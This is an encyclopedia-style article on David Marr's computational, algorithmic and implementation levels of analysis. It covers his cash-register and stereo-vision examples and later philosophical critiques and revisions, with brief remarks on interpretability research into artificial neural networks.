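# Marr's levels of analysis: criticisms, revisions and their use in interpretability research

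## Marr's three levels as first proposed, 1976–1982

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as brains, calculators and computer programs. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held that such a system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps that transform them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr gave the scheme its best-known form in *Vision*, published in 1982, after his death. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about it ever since, and some researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks.

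Marr criticised both neurophysiology and artificial intelligence in the 1970s for not analysing the tasks that brains and programs perform. Neurophysiologists had learned to record from single cells in the visual cortex and sort them by the patterns that made them fire. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, complained that this kind of work described the behaviour of cells without explaining it. In artificial intelligence, Marr thought, researchers too often mistook a program that performed a task for a theory of the task, and they frequently had to run the program to find out whether it would handle a new case.

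### The cash register

Marr's teaching example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The register adds. Why does it add, and not multiply? Marr answered with four rules that any shopper accepts:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not change the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not change it either.
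- A shopper who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

These correspond to the algebraic rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr called it a theorem that these rules define addition, so addition is the right function for a cash register to compute. This argument is the computational theory of the cash register, and it explains both what the register computes and why.

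Marr's mathematics is a little looser than he made it sound, because many operations besides addition obey the four algebraic rules (mathematicians call any such system an abelian group). One of them takes the cube root of the sum of the cubes, and a register that used it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. Singling out addition for whole-dollar prices requires a further constraint, such as that *n* items at a dollar each cost *n* dollars. The method still works, since the theorist can keep looking for constraints in the task itself until only one function satisfies them all.

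The process also needs a representation and an algorithm to run. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes powers of two easy to spot, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The algorithm depends on the representation. The register can add the rightmost column first and carry whenever the sum exceeds 9 in decimal or 1 in binary.

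The third level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A mechanical cash register uses gears and an electronic one uses chips, while a child with a pencil may follow the same steps. Marr also gave the example of a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Different algorithms can compute the same function, and different hardware can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

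### Stereo vision: one problem, two algorithms

Marr's real test case was stereo vision, the perception of depth from two eyes. It is a harder case than the cash register, which engineers built to add. The eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, so a spot on a surface falls at slightly different places in the two images. The size of that shift, called the disparity, depends on how far away the spot is. Disparity is simple to measure once the points in the left image have been matched with those in the right, but finding the correct matches is hard.

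Bela Julesz had demonstrated the difficulty in 1960 with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like noise to either eye alone but show shapes in depth when a viewer fuses them. The viewer has no objects to recognise or outlines to follow, and every dot on the left resembles every dot on the right. With four dots in each eye's view, there are 16 possible pairings, of which only four are correct.

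Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, looked for help in the physical world. (Tomaso Poggio was then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen.) A point on a surface has only one position at a time. Matter also holds together in objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. From these two facts they derived two rules for matching:

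- **Uniqueness:** each item in each image gets at most one disparity value.
- **Continuity:** disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because edges where depth jumps take up only a small part of an image.

The items being matched must be things like edges and surface markings. Raw brightness values are unsuitable because a single point in an image of a goldfish bowl may receive light from both the glass and the fish, so it has no single position in the world. Marr argued that if the items meet this condition, a matching that satisfies the constraints is guaranteed to be correct, and that ordinary scenes always allow one. This completes the computational theory, which does not specify how to find the matching.

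The algorithm of 1976 finds it with a network. Picture a cell for every position (*x*, *y*) and every disparity *d*. A cell in state 1 stands for "there is a match here at this depth", a cell in state 0 for "there is none". All the cells update together, over and over, by the rule

$$C^{(n+1)}_{xyd}=\sigma\left(\sum_{x'y'd'\in S(xyd)}C^{(n)}_{x'y'd'}-\varepsilon\sum_{x'y'd'\in O(xyd)}C^{(n)}_{x'y'd'}+C^{(0)}_{xyd}\right)$$

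Here $C^{(n)}_{xyd}$ is the state of the cell after *n* rounds. *S* is a small disc of neighbours at the same disparity, and active cells in it push the cell towards 1. *O* contains the cells that lie on the same line of sight from either eye, and active cells in it push the cell towards 0, with a strength set by the constant $\varepsilon$. $C^{(0)}$ is the starting state, with a 1 wherever two dots could match, including false matches. The threshold function $\sigma$ returns 1 if the total is high enough and 0 otherwise. For illustration, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the threshold is 3. A cell that started at 1, with five active neighbours in *S* and two active cells in *O*, has a total of 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which is below the threshold, so it switches off.

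The shape of *S* thus encodes continuity, and the shape of *O* encodes uniqueness. Marr and Poggio called the algorithm cooperative because local interactions alone produce a global order. In one of Marr's examples, a stereogram with dots over half its area and seven layers of disparity, the network reached the correct solution in 14 rounds. With an adjustable threshold, it could also handle very sparse patterns. But nobody had shown that it worked on natural images.

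The comparison with rival algorithms is Marr's best evidence that analyzing the problem is useful. Several researchers had built cooperative networks for stereo without first working out the constraints, and Marr found a mistake or an omission in nearly all of them. P. Dev's network, for example, allowed only one match along any direction outward from the viewer. This rule resembles uniqueness, but it rules out seeing both the surface and the bottom of a shallow lake. The correct rule forbids double matches along each eye's own line of sight.

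The cooperative algorithm was not a correct account of human vision, even though its computational theory was correct. The network can solve a stereogram without moving the eyes, whereas people whose eyes are held still can fuse images only over a range of about 6 to 18 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Some people can also fuse a pair when one image is 15 per cent larger than the other, and a badly blurred image still fuses with a sharp one. The cooperative approach explained none of this well. It was originally motivated by a 1967 experiment in which Fender and Julesz found that, once a viewer had fused two images, they could pull them some two degrees apart before fusion broke, but had to bring them much closer together before it returned. Cooperative networks show this kind of lag, but so does a system that just remembers the depths it has already found.

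Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, therefore proposed a coarse-to-fine algorithm:

1. Filter each image at four degrees of coarseness, and mark the places where the filtered signal changes sign, which roughly correspond to edges.
2. Match these marks between the eyes, at each coarseness separately, and only over disparities up to about the width of the filter. Coarse filters leave few marks, so false matches become rare even over a wide range.
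3. Use the rough disparities from the coarse filters to turn the eyes towards or away from each other, until the fine filters come within their own small range.
4. Store each result in a memory that holds the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, the "2½-D sketch".

The algorithm uses eye movements and a memory instead of the network's many simultaneous interactions. In *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm*, Grimson (1984) ran a modified version on a series of natural images.

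Marr held that the computational theory had stayed the same and only the algorithm had changed. If so, this is a case of multiple realisation in working science. But the theory gave no reason to prefer either algorithm as an account of human vision. In 1976 Marr and Poggio had expected that only physiology could settle whether the brain has the many layers of disparity detectors that their network required. By 1982 Marr credited the choice between the algorithms mainly to psychophysics, the measurement of what people perceive under controlled conditions.

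### From the fly to the three levels

The scheme began with flies. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Marr worked it out in long discussions in the spring of 1976, starting from a paper that he and Werner Reichardt had written on the fly's visual system. Reichardt and Poggio distinguished single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. At the level of behaviour, for example, they had an equation for how a fly turns to track a target:

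$$R=D(\psi)-r(\psi)\,\dot\psi$$

*R* is the visual input to the fly's steering, $\psi$ is the angle at which the target appears, and $\dot\psi$ is the speed at which that angle changes. *D* and *r* are measured functions, and *D* keeps the target in the centre of view.

Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, and Poggio thinks he was right. An equation for steering describes what the fly does, but a computational theory must also explain what problem the animal is solving and why this function solves it. Poggio regrets, however, that the joint work with Marr nearly lost a message he and Reichardt had stressed, that researchers must study a nervous system at all levels at once and use results from higher levels to guide experiments on lower ones.

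Marr and Poggio's joint paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with "mechanisms" between algorithms and hardware. Marr explained the difference between mechanisms and hardware in his working paper of August 1976. Adders, multipliers and memories are mechanisms, and transistors and neurons are the hardware that realises them. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the fast Fourier transform, a serial procedure, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method.

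| Reichardt and Poggio on the fly | Marr and Poggio's joint paper | Marr's *Vision* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the organism | Computation | Computational theory |
| Algorithms | Algorithms | Representation and algorithm |
| Single cells and circuits | Mechanisms, and below them hardware | Hardware implementation |

*Vision* has no separate level for mechanisms. Marr had admitted in the working paper that the line between algorithms and mechanisms was "rather subtle", which may be why he dropped the distinction. The number of levels was never fixed. Marr used only two in *Representing visual information*, and Poggio's 2012 revision added learning and evolution at the top.

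### What Marr claimed for the levels

Later critics attack three claims that Marr tended to make in one breath, though the arguments for them are different.

Marr held that the computational level matters most and is the best place to start. The 1976 working paper had already described the top level as the most neglected and "also the most important". In *Vision*, Marr argued for this priority on the grounds that the computations behind perception depend more on the problems to be solved than on the hardware. He wrote that an algorithm "is likely to be understood more readily" by studying the problem than by studying the mechanism. He said that studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", because the feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

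Because of the word "only", the analogy supports the view that studying neurons is not enough, but leaves open whether a researcher should study them first or last. The faulty stereo networks are better evidence about the order of work, though even they can support either order, since findings about human viewers exposed the flaws in the cooperative algorithm. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, calls Marr's attitude "favouritism" and points out that much of the theory of vision Marr built in this way proved a dead end for computer vision.

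Marr also claimed that the levels are largely independent. In 1976 he and Poggio called their four levels "nearly independent"; by 1982 he described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The argument for this is based on multiple realisation. If many algorithms compute the same function, then knowing the function does not settle which algorithm is used. Marr granted that hardware influences the choice of algorithm. Brains have far more connections per component than digital computers, so parallel algorithms suit them better. In a dialogue near the end of *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he included the objection that the computational theory cannot be "so independent of the other levels".

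The objection has some force. Although a function does not determine which algorithm computes it, a researcher may still need to study the algorithm or the hardware to discover the function. This problem hardly arises with a cash register, since everyone knows what it is for. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), a review from the philosophy department at Edinburgh, makes the related point that Marr introduced all three levels using machines that people had designed, then moved on to brains without commenting on the change.

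Marr also claimed that one must understand a device at all three levels before one has "understood it completely". He meant this of whole systems and did not demand three explanations for every phenomenon. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb, for example, is explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but an explanation of the flipping must also include the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions.

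### Artificial neural networks

The later parts of this dispute concern artificial neural networks. Like the stereo network of 1976, they consist of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, much as a cell in Marr and Poggio's network did. The unit's output is called its activation. Marr and Poggio designed their connections by hand, from constraints they could state, whereas the weights in a modern network come from training, in which a program adjusts them in many small steps to improve a score on examples. This score, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text, is the training objective. Engineers can therefore read every weight and activation of a finished network, and know what they trained it to do, without knowing what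 procedure it uses. Interpretability research tries to find that procedure. Its mechanistic branch looks for the information that activations represent and the operations that turn inputs into outputs, and checks its proposals by changing parts of the network and observing the effect on its behaviour.

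## Whether the levels can be studied separately, 1985–2021

Marr's levels soon became part of a dispute about human memory. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a connectionist model, an artificial neural network offered as a theory of how people think. It stored each memory as a pattern of activity across many units, and used the same units and connections for many memories. Older models stored each item in its own place. In John Morton's 1969 logogen model, for example, each word has its own detector, called a logogen, which fires once it has gathered enough evidence.

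In *A question of levels*, Broadbent (1985) accepted that memory is probably distributed but denied that this mattered to psychological theory. According to Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he argued that distributed storage is a matter of implementation, whereas psychological theory belongs at the computational level, so psychological evidence has no bearing on whether memory is distributed.

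If the network is only the hardware on which something like the logogen model runs, both theories can be true, and no experiment on memory can favour one over the other. They compete only if the network is a different algorithm, in which case experiments may show that one of them is wrong.

Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had skipped the algorithmic level, to which most psychological theories belong, including the logogen model. A computational theory in Marr's sense specifies a function. It has no bearing on how long people take to compute the function, which problems they find hard or how noise affects them, which is what psychologists measure. Marr's work on stereo vision supports their argument, since he preferred the 1979 algorithm to the 1976 one mainly because of evidence from human viewers.

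Broadbent had also pointed out that a system with local storage can compute anything a distributed one can. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this equivalence too weak to matter, using sorting as an example. Every correct sorting procedure returns the same list, but some take far longer than others, so a psychologist who wants to know how people sort has to treat them as different theories. With 1,000 items, comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones takes about 10,000.

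The two memory models also differ in how they handle repetition. People recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit depends on whether they heard it or read it, and even on the format of the print. A logogen theorist can explain this by adding more logogens for the same word, but must then decide how many there are. The distributed model requires no such decision, because any change that alters the pattern of activity also alters the benefit. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that some local models could match their results on other data. They insisted, reasonably, that two models can make the same predictions without one implementing the other.

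Rumelhart and McClelland did not claim, however, that everything between the function and the neurons was a single level. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the network to the assembly code that a compiler produces from it. Rumelhart and McClelland objected that the two match exactly only because of the compiler. Programs written directly in assembly code can correspond to nothing in Pascal, and the brain has no compiler. They preferred a comparison with physics, where Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory very well over a wide range and fails outside it. Logogens would then be a handy approximation to what the network does. That may be right, but in saying so they concede something to Broadbent, because a theory and its approximation are not rivals in the ordinary way.

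### Hardware and the search for algorithms

Even if Broadbent was right to call the network an implementation, it would not follow that psychologists can ignore it. Chater and Oaksford (1990) argued this in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* against Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols and that connectionism is a theory of how the brain implements it. Chater and Oaksford accepted the label "implementation" but pointed out that "independent of the implementation" can mean two things. It can mean that someone can specify a process without mentioning the hardware, as a programmer can understand a program without knowing which chip will run it. It can also mean that the hardware has no effect on the process, which nobody on either side believed.

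Chater and Oaksford's best example is addition. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first until the second reaches zero. This always gives the right answer, but it takes a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, which most people can do in under a second. Because neurons are slow, a common estimate at the time allowed about 100 sequential steps in any mental process that takes less than a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural firings were the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answered that the limit could be a hundred times higher and still rule out a great many algorithms. It would rule out adding by ones, but not the method children learn at school, which needs only seven columns for this sum.

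Hardware affects the errors a system makes as well as its speed. If a network represents similar things with similar patterns, damage will often make it retrieve something related, such as one fruit instead of another. A system that assigns its codes arbitrarily doesn't have this tendency, even if it spreads each code over a wide area of memory.

Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, found a similar confusion in Marr's doctrine of independence. They accepted the formal point that machines with quite different designs can run the same algorithm, since an algorithm contains no reference to vacuum tubes or calcium ions. But they thought researchers probably could not discover the brain's algorithm without studying the brain.

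They argued that the space of possible computations is too vast for psychology and engineering alone to narrow down. Evolution also modifies what is already there, so its solutions may look nothing like a good engineer's. A clever design for a stand-alone stereo-vision device might not fit the rest of an animal's nervous system. An animal also has to decide quickly where to run from a predator, so a rough answer now is better than a perfect one in several minutes. They added that Marr had drawn heavily on neurobiology to choose his problems and devise his algorithms, despite his official doctrine.

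I̶t is worth being exact about how much this proves.

The hundred-step limit rules out some algorithms but does not identify which one is used. Column addition, a memorised table and any number of parallel methods would all satisfy it. The argument also does not settle whether a researcher should look at neurons first, but it does show that behaviour alone was not enough in the case of addition. Excluding counting requires both measuring how long the addition takes and knowing how fast neurons work.

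### Levels within levels

Churchland and colleagues also objected to treating the brain as if it had one implementation level, as both sides have done so far. The nervous system has organised structure at many scales, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude in size and including molecules, synapses, neurons, circuits, maps and whole systems. At each scale a researcher can ask what a structure does and what carries out that function.

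Which of Marr's levels something belongs to can depend on the question being asked. An action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its fibre, is an implementation to someone studying how neurons communicate, because it is the physical means of sending an all-or-none signal, but to someone studying how ions move across the membrane, it is the result of a computation that combines many inputs.

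The philosopher Ron McClamrock turned this observation into a revision of the scheme in *Marr's Three Levels* (1991). He began by separating two ways in which explanations can differ. One explanation can differ from another in grain, when it breaks a system into smaller parts, or in context, when it describes the same parts by their role in the whole. An air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling the valve a choke adds information about its surroundings, but the description is no coarser or finer because the part is the same size.

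Marr's step from the computational to the algorithmic level changes both what the description is about and how detailed it is. The cash register's computational theory is about numbers and addition. Its algorithm is about numerals, which are marks with a shape and a position, and it breaks the addition into smaller operations. The step from algorithm to hardware also changes both.

McClamrock then considered three ways to interpret Marr's levels. If they are layers of the system, Marr was committed to the brain having exactly three, which is an empirical claim and probably false. A computer, for example, may run one program on top of another, which itself runs on top of a third. If the levels differ only in context, the scheme leaves out the way an algorithm divides a task into finer steps. If they differ both in context and in how finely they divide the task, the scheme combines two changes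 that can occur separately.

McClamrock's solution was to let each system have as many levels of organisation as it turns out to have, and to ask three questions at every level where there is an algorithm: what the parts and steps are, what they contribute to the system as a whole, and what carries out the basic steps. The table applies these questions to one of his examples, a Lisp program that works on a list of students in order of their exam marks.

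| Level of organisation | The step itself | What it contributes | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp program | Take the first item on the list | Finds the student with the best mark | A sequence of machine instructions |
| Machine instructions | Copy a number from a place in memory | Takes the first item on the list | Electronic circuits |

The machine instructions appear in both rows, as the implementation of the Lisp step and as an algorithm in their own right. This version keeps most of what made Marr's scheme attractive: the three questions, multiple realisation, and the point that one must know what a thing is for in order to know which details matter. Someone who thought the heart's function was to make noise, for example, would study the resonance of its chambers. The version drops the claims that the brain has exactly three levels, that implementation is always physical,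 and that only one level counts as the algorithm.

McClamrock therefore saw no point in the 1985 dispute over which model occupied the algorithmic level. A connectionist network might carry out the basic steps of a more traditional model, and both could be algorithms. The remaining question is how well a model fits the system's behavior. A device that fails only on astronomically large numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that fails above 7 is not. Similarly, the logogen model is worth keeping if people behave as it predicts over a wide enough range. Experiments, rather than the choice of label, can settle whether they do.

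McClamrock's case for only three perspectives is weaker than the rest of his argument. Two kinds of change, each going up or down, should give four ways to leave any given description, and so five perspectives including the original. He reduced them to three partly on the grounds that top-down research has priority, because without an account of function a researcher cannot tell which small parts to group into larger ones. But Churchland and colleagues had disputed that priority three years earlier. Researchers who record from many neurons at once may find groups that are active together before they know what the groups do.

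Another objection is specific to brains. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, agrees that one can ask what a computer computes at every level from the processor to the logic gate, but says Churchland and Sejnowski were not entitled to assume the same of the brain. A membrane, for example, might let ions through without computing anything. McClamrock's version is compatible with this objection, because he left open how many levels of the brain have algorithms and allowed that there might be none.

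### Analogue computation

All of these critics kept the distinction between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it, even if they drew it in different places. The philosopher Corey Maley argued in *The physicality of representation* (2021) that analogue computers have no such distinction. He calls a device analogue if it represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that grows and shrinks with it, whereas most people use the word to mean continuous. The column in a mercury thermometer, for example, gets longer as the temperature rises. In a digital thermometer, the numeral "55" is no bigger than "54", and a reader has to know how digits work to see that it stands for a larger number.

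The simplest example is a junction in an electrical circuit. Suppose that a current of 3 milliamps stands for the number 3, a current of 5 milliamps stands for 5, and the two wires meet and continue as one. Charge does not pile up at the junction, so what flows in must flow out:

$$I_{\text{out}}=I_1+I_2=3+5=8\ \text{milliamps}$$

By Kirchhoff's current law, the current leaving a junction equals the total current entering it, so currents of 3 and 5 units combine into 8 without digits, columns or carries. A digital adder represents 3 as 0011 and 5 as 0101 and adds them column by column from the right. Each of the first three columns gives 0 and carries 1, and the last carry puts a 1 in the fourth column, making 1000, or 8. Churchland and colleagues had already described resistor networks that use Kirchhoff's laws in this way to solve problems in early vision.

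Maley's own case is an electronic analogue computer that solves a differential equation. A digital computer usually does this in small steps. In the Runge–Kutta method, for example, it estimates the slope of the solution four times for every step of length *h*, and moves forward by a weighted average:

$$y_{n+1}=y_n+\tfrac{h}{6}\left(k_1+2k_2+2k_3+k_4\right)$$

The analogue machine has an integrator, a component whose output voltage is the accumulated total of its input. Maley says the integrator uses no algorithm in anything like the usual sense. The voltage is both the representation and the hardware, so Marr's lower two levels become one.

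But someone could describe the junction more abstractly, as representing each number by a magnitude that adds up when two are joined, and then joining them. Two rods laid end to end fit this description, as do two jugs of water emptied into a bowl. The description looks a lot like one at Marr's middle level, because it does not mention electricity and it differs from column addition, which computes the same function.

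A slide rule is analogue by Maley's definition, yet it has an algorithm that does not depend on sliding pieces of wood. To multiply 2 by 3, the user places lengths proportional to log 2 and log 3 end to end and reads off the number whose logarithm is the total, which is 6. Someone with a pencil and a table of logarithms can follow the same procedure by looking up the two logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm is the sum. The same is true of the machine that solves differential equations, since engineers could build its arrangement of adders and integrators from wheels and discs.

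The levels therefore collapse only for single operations such as the junction's, and digital computers have those too. When a transistor switches, for example, there is no further procedure to describe. The description of the procedure ends sooner in an analogue machine, because one component does what would take a digital machine many steps.

Maley is right, though, that analogue representation restricts the hardware more than digital representation does. Digits can use any medium with enough distinguishable states, even coloured squares. The junction's method needs a quantity that physically adds. Temperature would not work, because two cups of water at 40 degrees combine into water that is still at 40 degrees. Maley might also reply that any description in terms of magnitudes already describes the medium. The disagreement is then largely about what to call computation. Gualtiero Piccinini's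 account requires computation to be independent of the medium, and Maley rejects that account in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*.

Maley claimed that the brain needs only two levels of analysis to the extent that it is an analogue computer. By his definition, the brain could be analogue even though action potentials are all-or-none. Sand in an hourglass represents time by its amount, whether or not it falls grain by grain, and a neuron that fires faster for a stronger stimulus would similarly represent strength by its firing rate. But a large network of such neurons could still have an algorithm, as the slide rule does.

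### Three kinds of independence

Pillow quotes a blunter objection that the neuroscientist Tony Movshon made in a 2012 debate. Movshon said that Marr's separation of algorithm from implementation is "absolutely wrong" for anyone who believes that "the connection is the computation". But Marr and Poggio's 1976 stereo network already computed through its connections, and the pattern of those connections is abstract and can be run as a program on a digital computer. Movshon's remark is more convincing as research advice, since anyone who wants to know how an unfamiliar network works should look at its connections.

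Marr's defenders can fairly say that he didn't treat the levels as completely independent, since he granted that hardware influences the choice of algorithm. But "loosely coupled" could mean any of three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The safest claim is that the levels are conceptually distinct, because each concerns a different question. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend this claim in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, arguing that each level has its own methods and contributes something the others cannot. McClamrock's revision also preserves the distinction. Maley's junction is the hardest case for the claim, but one can still state the function, the method of joining magnitudes and the physical law separately.

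A stronger claim is that the levels are in fact independent, so that the answer at one leaves the answers at the others open. This is true to varying degrees. Many algorithms can perform addition, and small neural networks trained on clock arithmetic can reach the same answers in different ways. But slow neurons rule out some algorithms, as do limits on memory and time. Pillow also counts those limits as a reason against separating the levels.

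In practice, the most important claim is that researchers can work on one level without studying the others. Pillow grants that this suits digital computers, where a programmer can choose a sorting algorithm before considering the hardware. A biologist, however, has to find out which algorithm the animal uses. Marr's own argument from multiple realisation counts against studying the levels separately here, because the more algorithms there are that compute a given function, the less a researcher learns about the brain's algorithm from knowing the function, and the more other evidence they need.

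## What the computational level describes, 1991–2017

Those who argued over separating the levels assumed that everyone knew what a computational theory was. Marr had written that it covers what a system does and why, but he never explained "what" and "why" at length. The philosophers Shagrir and Bechtel, who defended the three levels in 2015, call his remarks on the subject "brief and somewhat vague" in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. Readers had to infer what he wanted the computational level to contain from his theories of particular visual tasks.

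In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik finds it unclear what it would take to show that a system's goal is "appropriate", Marr's word for the answer to the why question. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Gualtiero Piccinini calls Marr's distinction "a mess", partly because Marr moved freely between a system's inputs, such as numerals, and what those inputs represent, such as numbers.

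### The neural integrator

A small group of cells in the brainstem makes a good test case, and several of these philosophers use it. The tissue around the eyeball is elastic and pulls the eye back towards the centre, so the muscles have to keep pulling to hold the gaze to one side. But the signals that start an eye movement are often brief, and they encode velocity. This is true whether the eyes are jumping to a new target, following a moving one or compensating for a turn of the head. The brain therefore has to turn a velocity signal into a lasting position signal, and the cells that do this are the neural integrator. Ideally they compute

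$$E(t)=E(0)+\int_0^t \dot{E}(s)\,ds$$

where *E* is the position of the eye and $\dot{E}$ is its velocity. If the eyes start straight ahead and a signal for 200 degrees per second lasts a twentieth of a second, the output rises to 10 degrees and stays there after the signal has stopped.

People can hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, without seeing whether their gaze has drifted, so the brain must store the eyes' position. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the cells for horizontal eye movements seem to lie in two small nuclei. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a model by Sebastian Seung in which every cell connects to every other. Each eye position has one self-sustaining pattern of activity, and together these patterns form a continuous line. A burst of velocity signals pushes the network off the line,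 and it then settles at a new point, which represents the new eye position.

### The function and its fit

Frances Egan holds that the core of a computational theory is the mathematical function the system computes. The cells in the brainstem compute an integral, and the same description would fit a device that calculates the amount of water in a tank from the rate of flow. The description leaves out the eyes, the muscles and the neurons. It also leaves out what the signals represent, which Egan treats as a "gloss" that connects the mathematics to the ability a psychologist wants to explain.

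Egan thinks such a description explains something because mathematicians already understand integration. Once a researcher recognises the system as an integrator, otherwise confusing records of inputs and outputs make sense, and the researcher can predict outputs for untested inputs. The description also provides a standard for error. If the output should be 10 degrees but is 8, the system has miscalculated, whereas a list of the cells' physical states provides no such standard. Saying that a system computes a function also claims more than that a formula fits its behaviour, since Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets even though the planets do not compute them.

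Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argued that this covers only the "what". The "why" has to show that the function suits the task because it matches a mathematical relation outside the system. Bechtel and Shagrir apply this to the integrator. The network computes an integral, and an eye's position is also the integral of its velocity, so the network mirrors a relation in the eye it controls. Factorising the inputs would not move the eyes to the right place, because velocity and position are not related in that way. The match also helped theorists discover what the network computes. After experimenters found that it received velocity pulses and produced position codes, theorists quickly inferred that it was integrating.

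These two readings are closer than they appear in the debate. In 2017 Egan also held that a full explanation must add facts about the environment, and she counted such facts as part of Marr's top level. Shagrir and Bechtel agree with her that the content of the representations is not explanatory, but they deny that the mathematics explains anything before someone has connected it to the world.

Stereo vision is a better case for settling this than the integrator, since position is by definition the integral of velocity in any environment. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity changes abruptly almost everywhere. In that world, a system that obeyed Marr and Poggio's continuity rule would compute the same function as before but no longer find the correct matches. So the function alone cannot explain why human stereo vision succeeds.

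The match does not fully answer the why question either. It shows that integrating velocity gives position, but not why the brain needs a position signal. The brain needs one because elastic tissue pulls the eyeball back from where the muscles leave it, and the animal has to keep its gaze steady to see well. Without that pull, velocity commands would be enough. Marr's word "appropriate" has to cover both the fit between the function and the world and the animal's use of the result.

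### Competence and performance

Marr compared computational theories to the linguist Noam Chomsky's notion of competence. Competence is what an idealised speaker can do, leaving aside tiredness, distraction and limited memory, which affect only performance. Some philosophers therefore take the computational level to describe an ideal, and the lower levels to describe what the system actually does.

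Real integrators are imperfect, so this reading has an obvious application. Suppose that the stored position leaks away at a rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=v-\frac{E}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the velocity signal and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how slow the leak is. If $\tau$ is 20 seconds, eyes that start 10 degrees to one side drift back to about 6 degrees in 10 seconds. On the competence reading, the computational theory is still perfect integration, and the leak is explained at the levels below.

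Piccinini objects that Chomsky's competence contains more than Marr's computational level does, because a theory of competence includes rules for producing and recognising sentences. The computational level specifies only which output goes with which input. The integral above, for example, does not describe any steps for working out the total.

A more serious difficulty is that the mathematics does not identify which function is the ideal one. The leaky equation also defines a function, and the faulty network computes it without error. Calling the drift a mistake requires knowing that the network's purpose is to hold the eyes still. This is a problem for both Egan's account of mistakes and the competence reading, since both need a standard that comes from that purpose.

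Mark Blokpoel argued in 2017 that the lower levels should implement the computational-level function exactly. *On the Relation Between Marr's Levels*, a reply to him, argues that this is too strict because it forces the computational level to include details that belong at the lower levels. The theory of the integrator, for instance, would have to include the leak. That is a drawback if the theory is supposed to explain what the cells are for, but not if it is supposed to predict what they do.

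### Sketches of mechanisms

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, gave the computational level a more modest role. A mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon. Psychologists often break an ability into simpler abilities without saying which parts have them, and Piccinini and Craver argue that the result is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure missing. On this view, "integrator" names a function without identifying what performs it, and the explanation is complete when neuroscientists have identified the cells and connections that do. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychological explanation is neither distinct from neuroscience nor independent of it.

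This rests on a general standard that David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed for models in neuroscience. A model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between components. The mechanists argue that without a rule of this kind, nobody can tell a model of how a system works from a model of how it might work. The worry is fair because Marr and Poggio's two stereo algorithms both matched the images, but only one was a plausible account of human vision.

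Egan answers that the integrator fails the test even though researchers understand its mechanism quite well. In Seung's model, only the state of the whole network represents an eye position. No single cell or subset of cells does, and the whole network is not one of its own components. A mechanist can reply that a collective state is an organisational feature, which the rule allows. Egan thinks that, on that reading, the rule requires only that some neural hardware realises the model.

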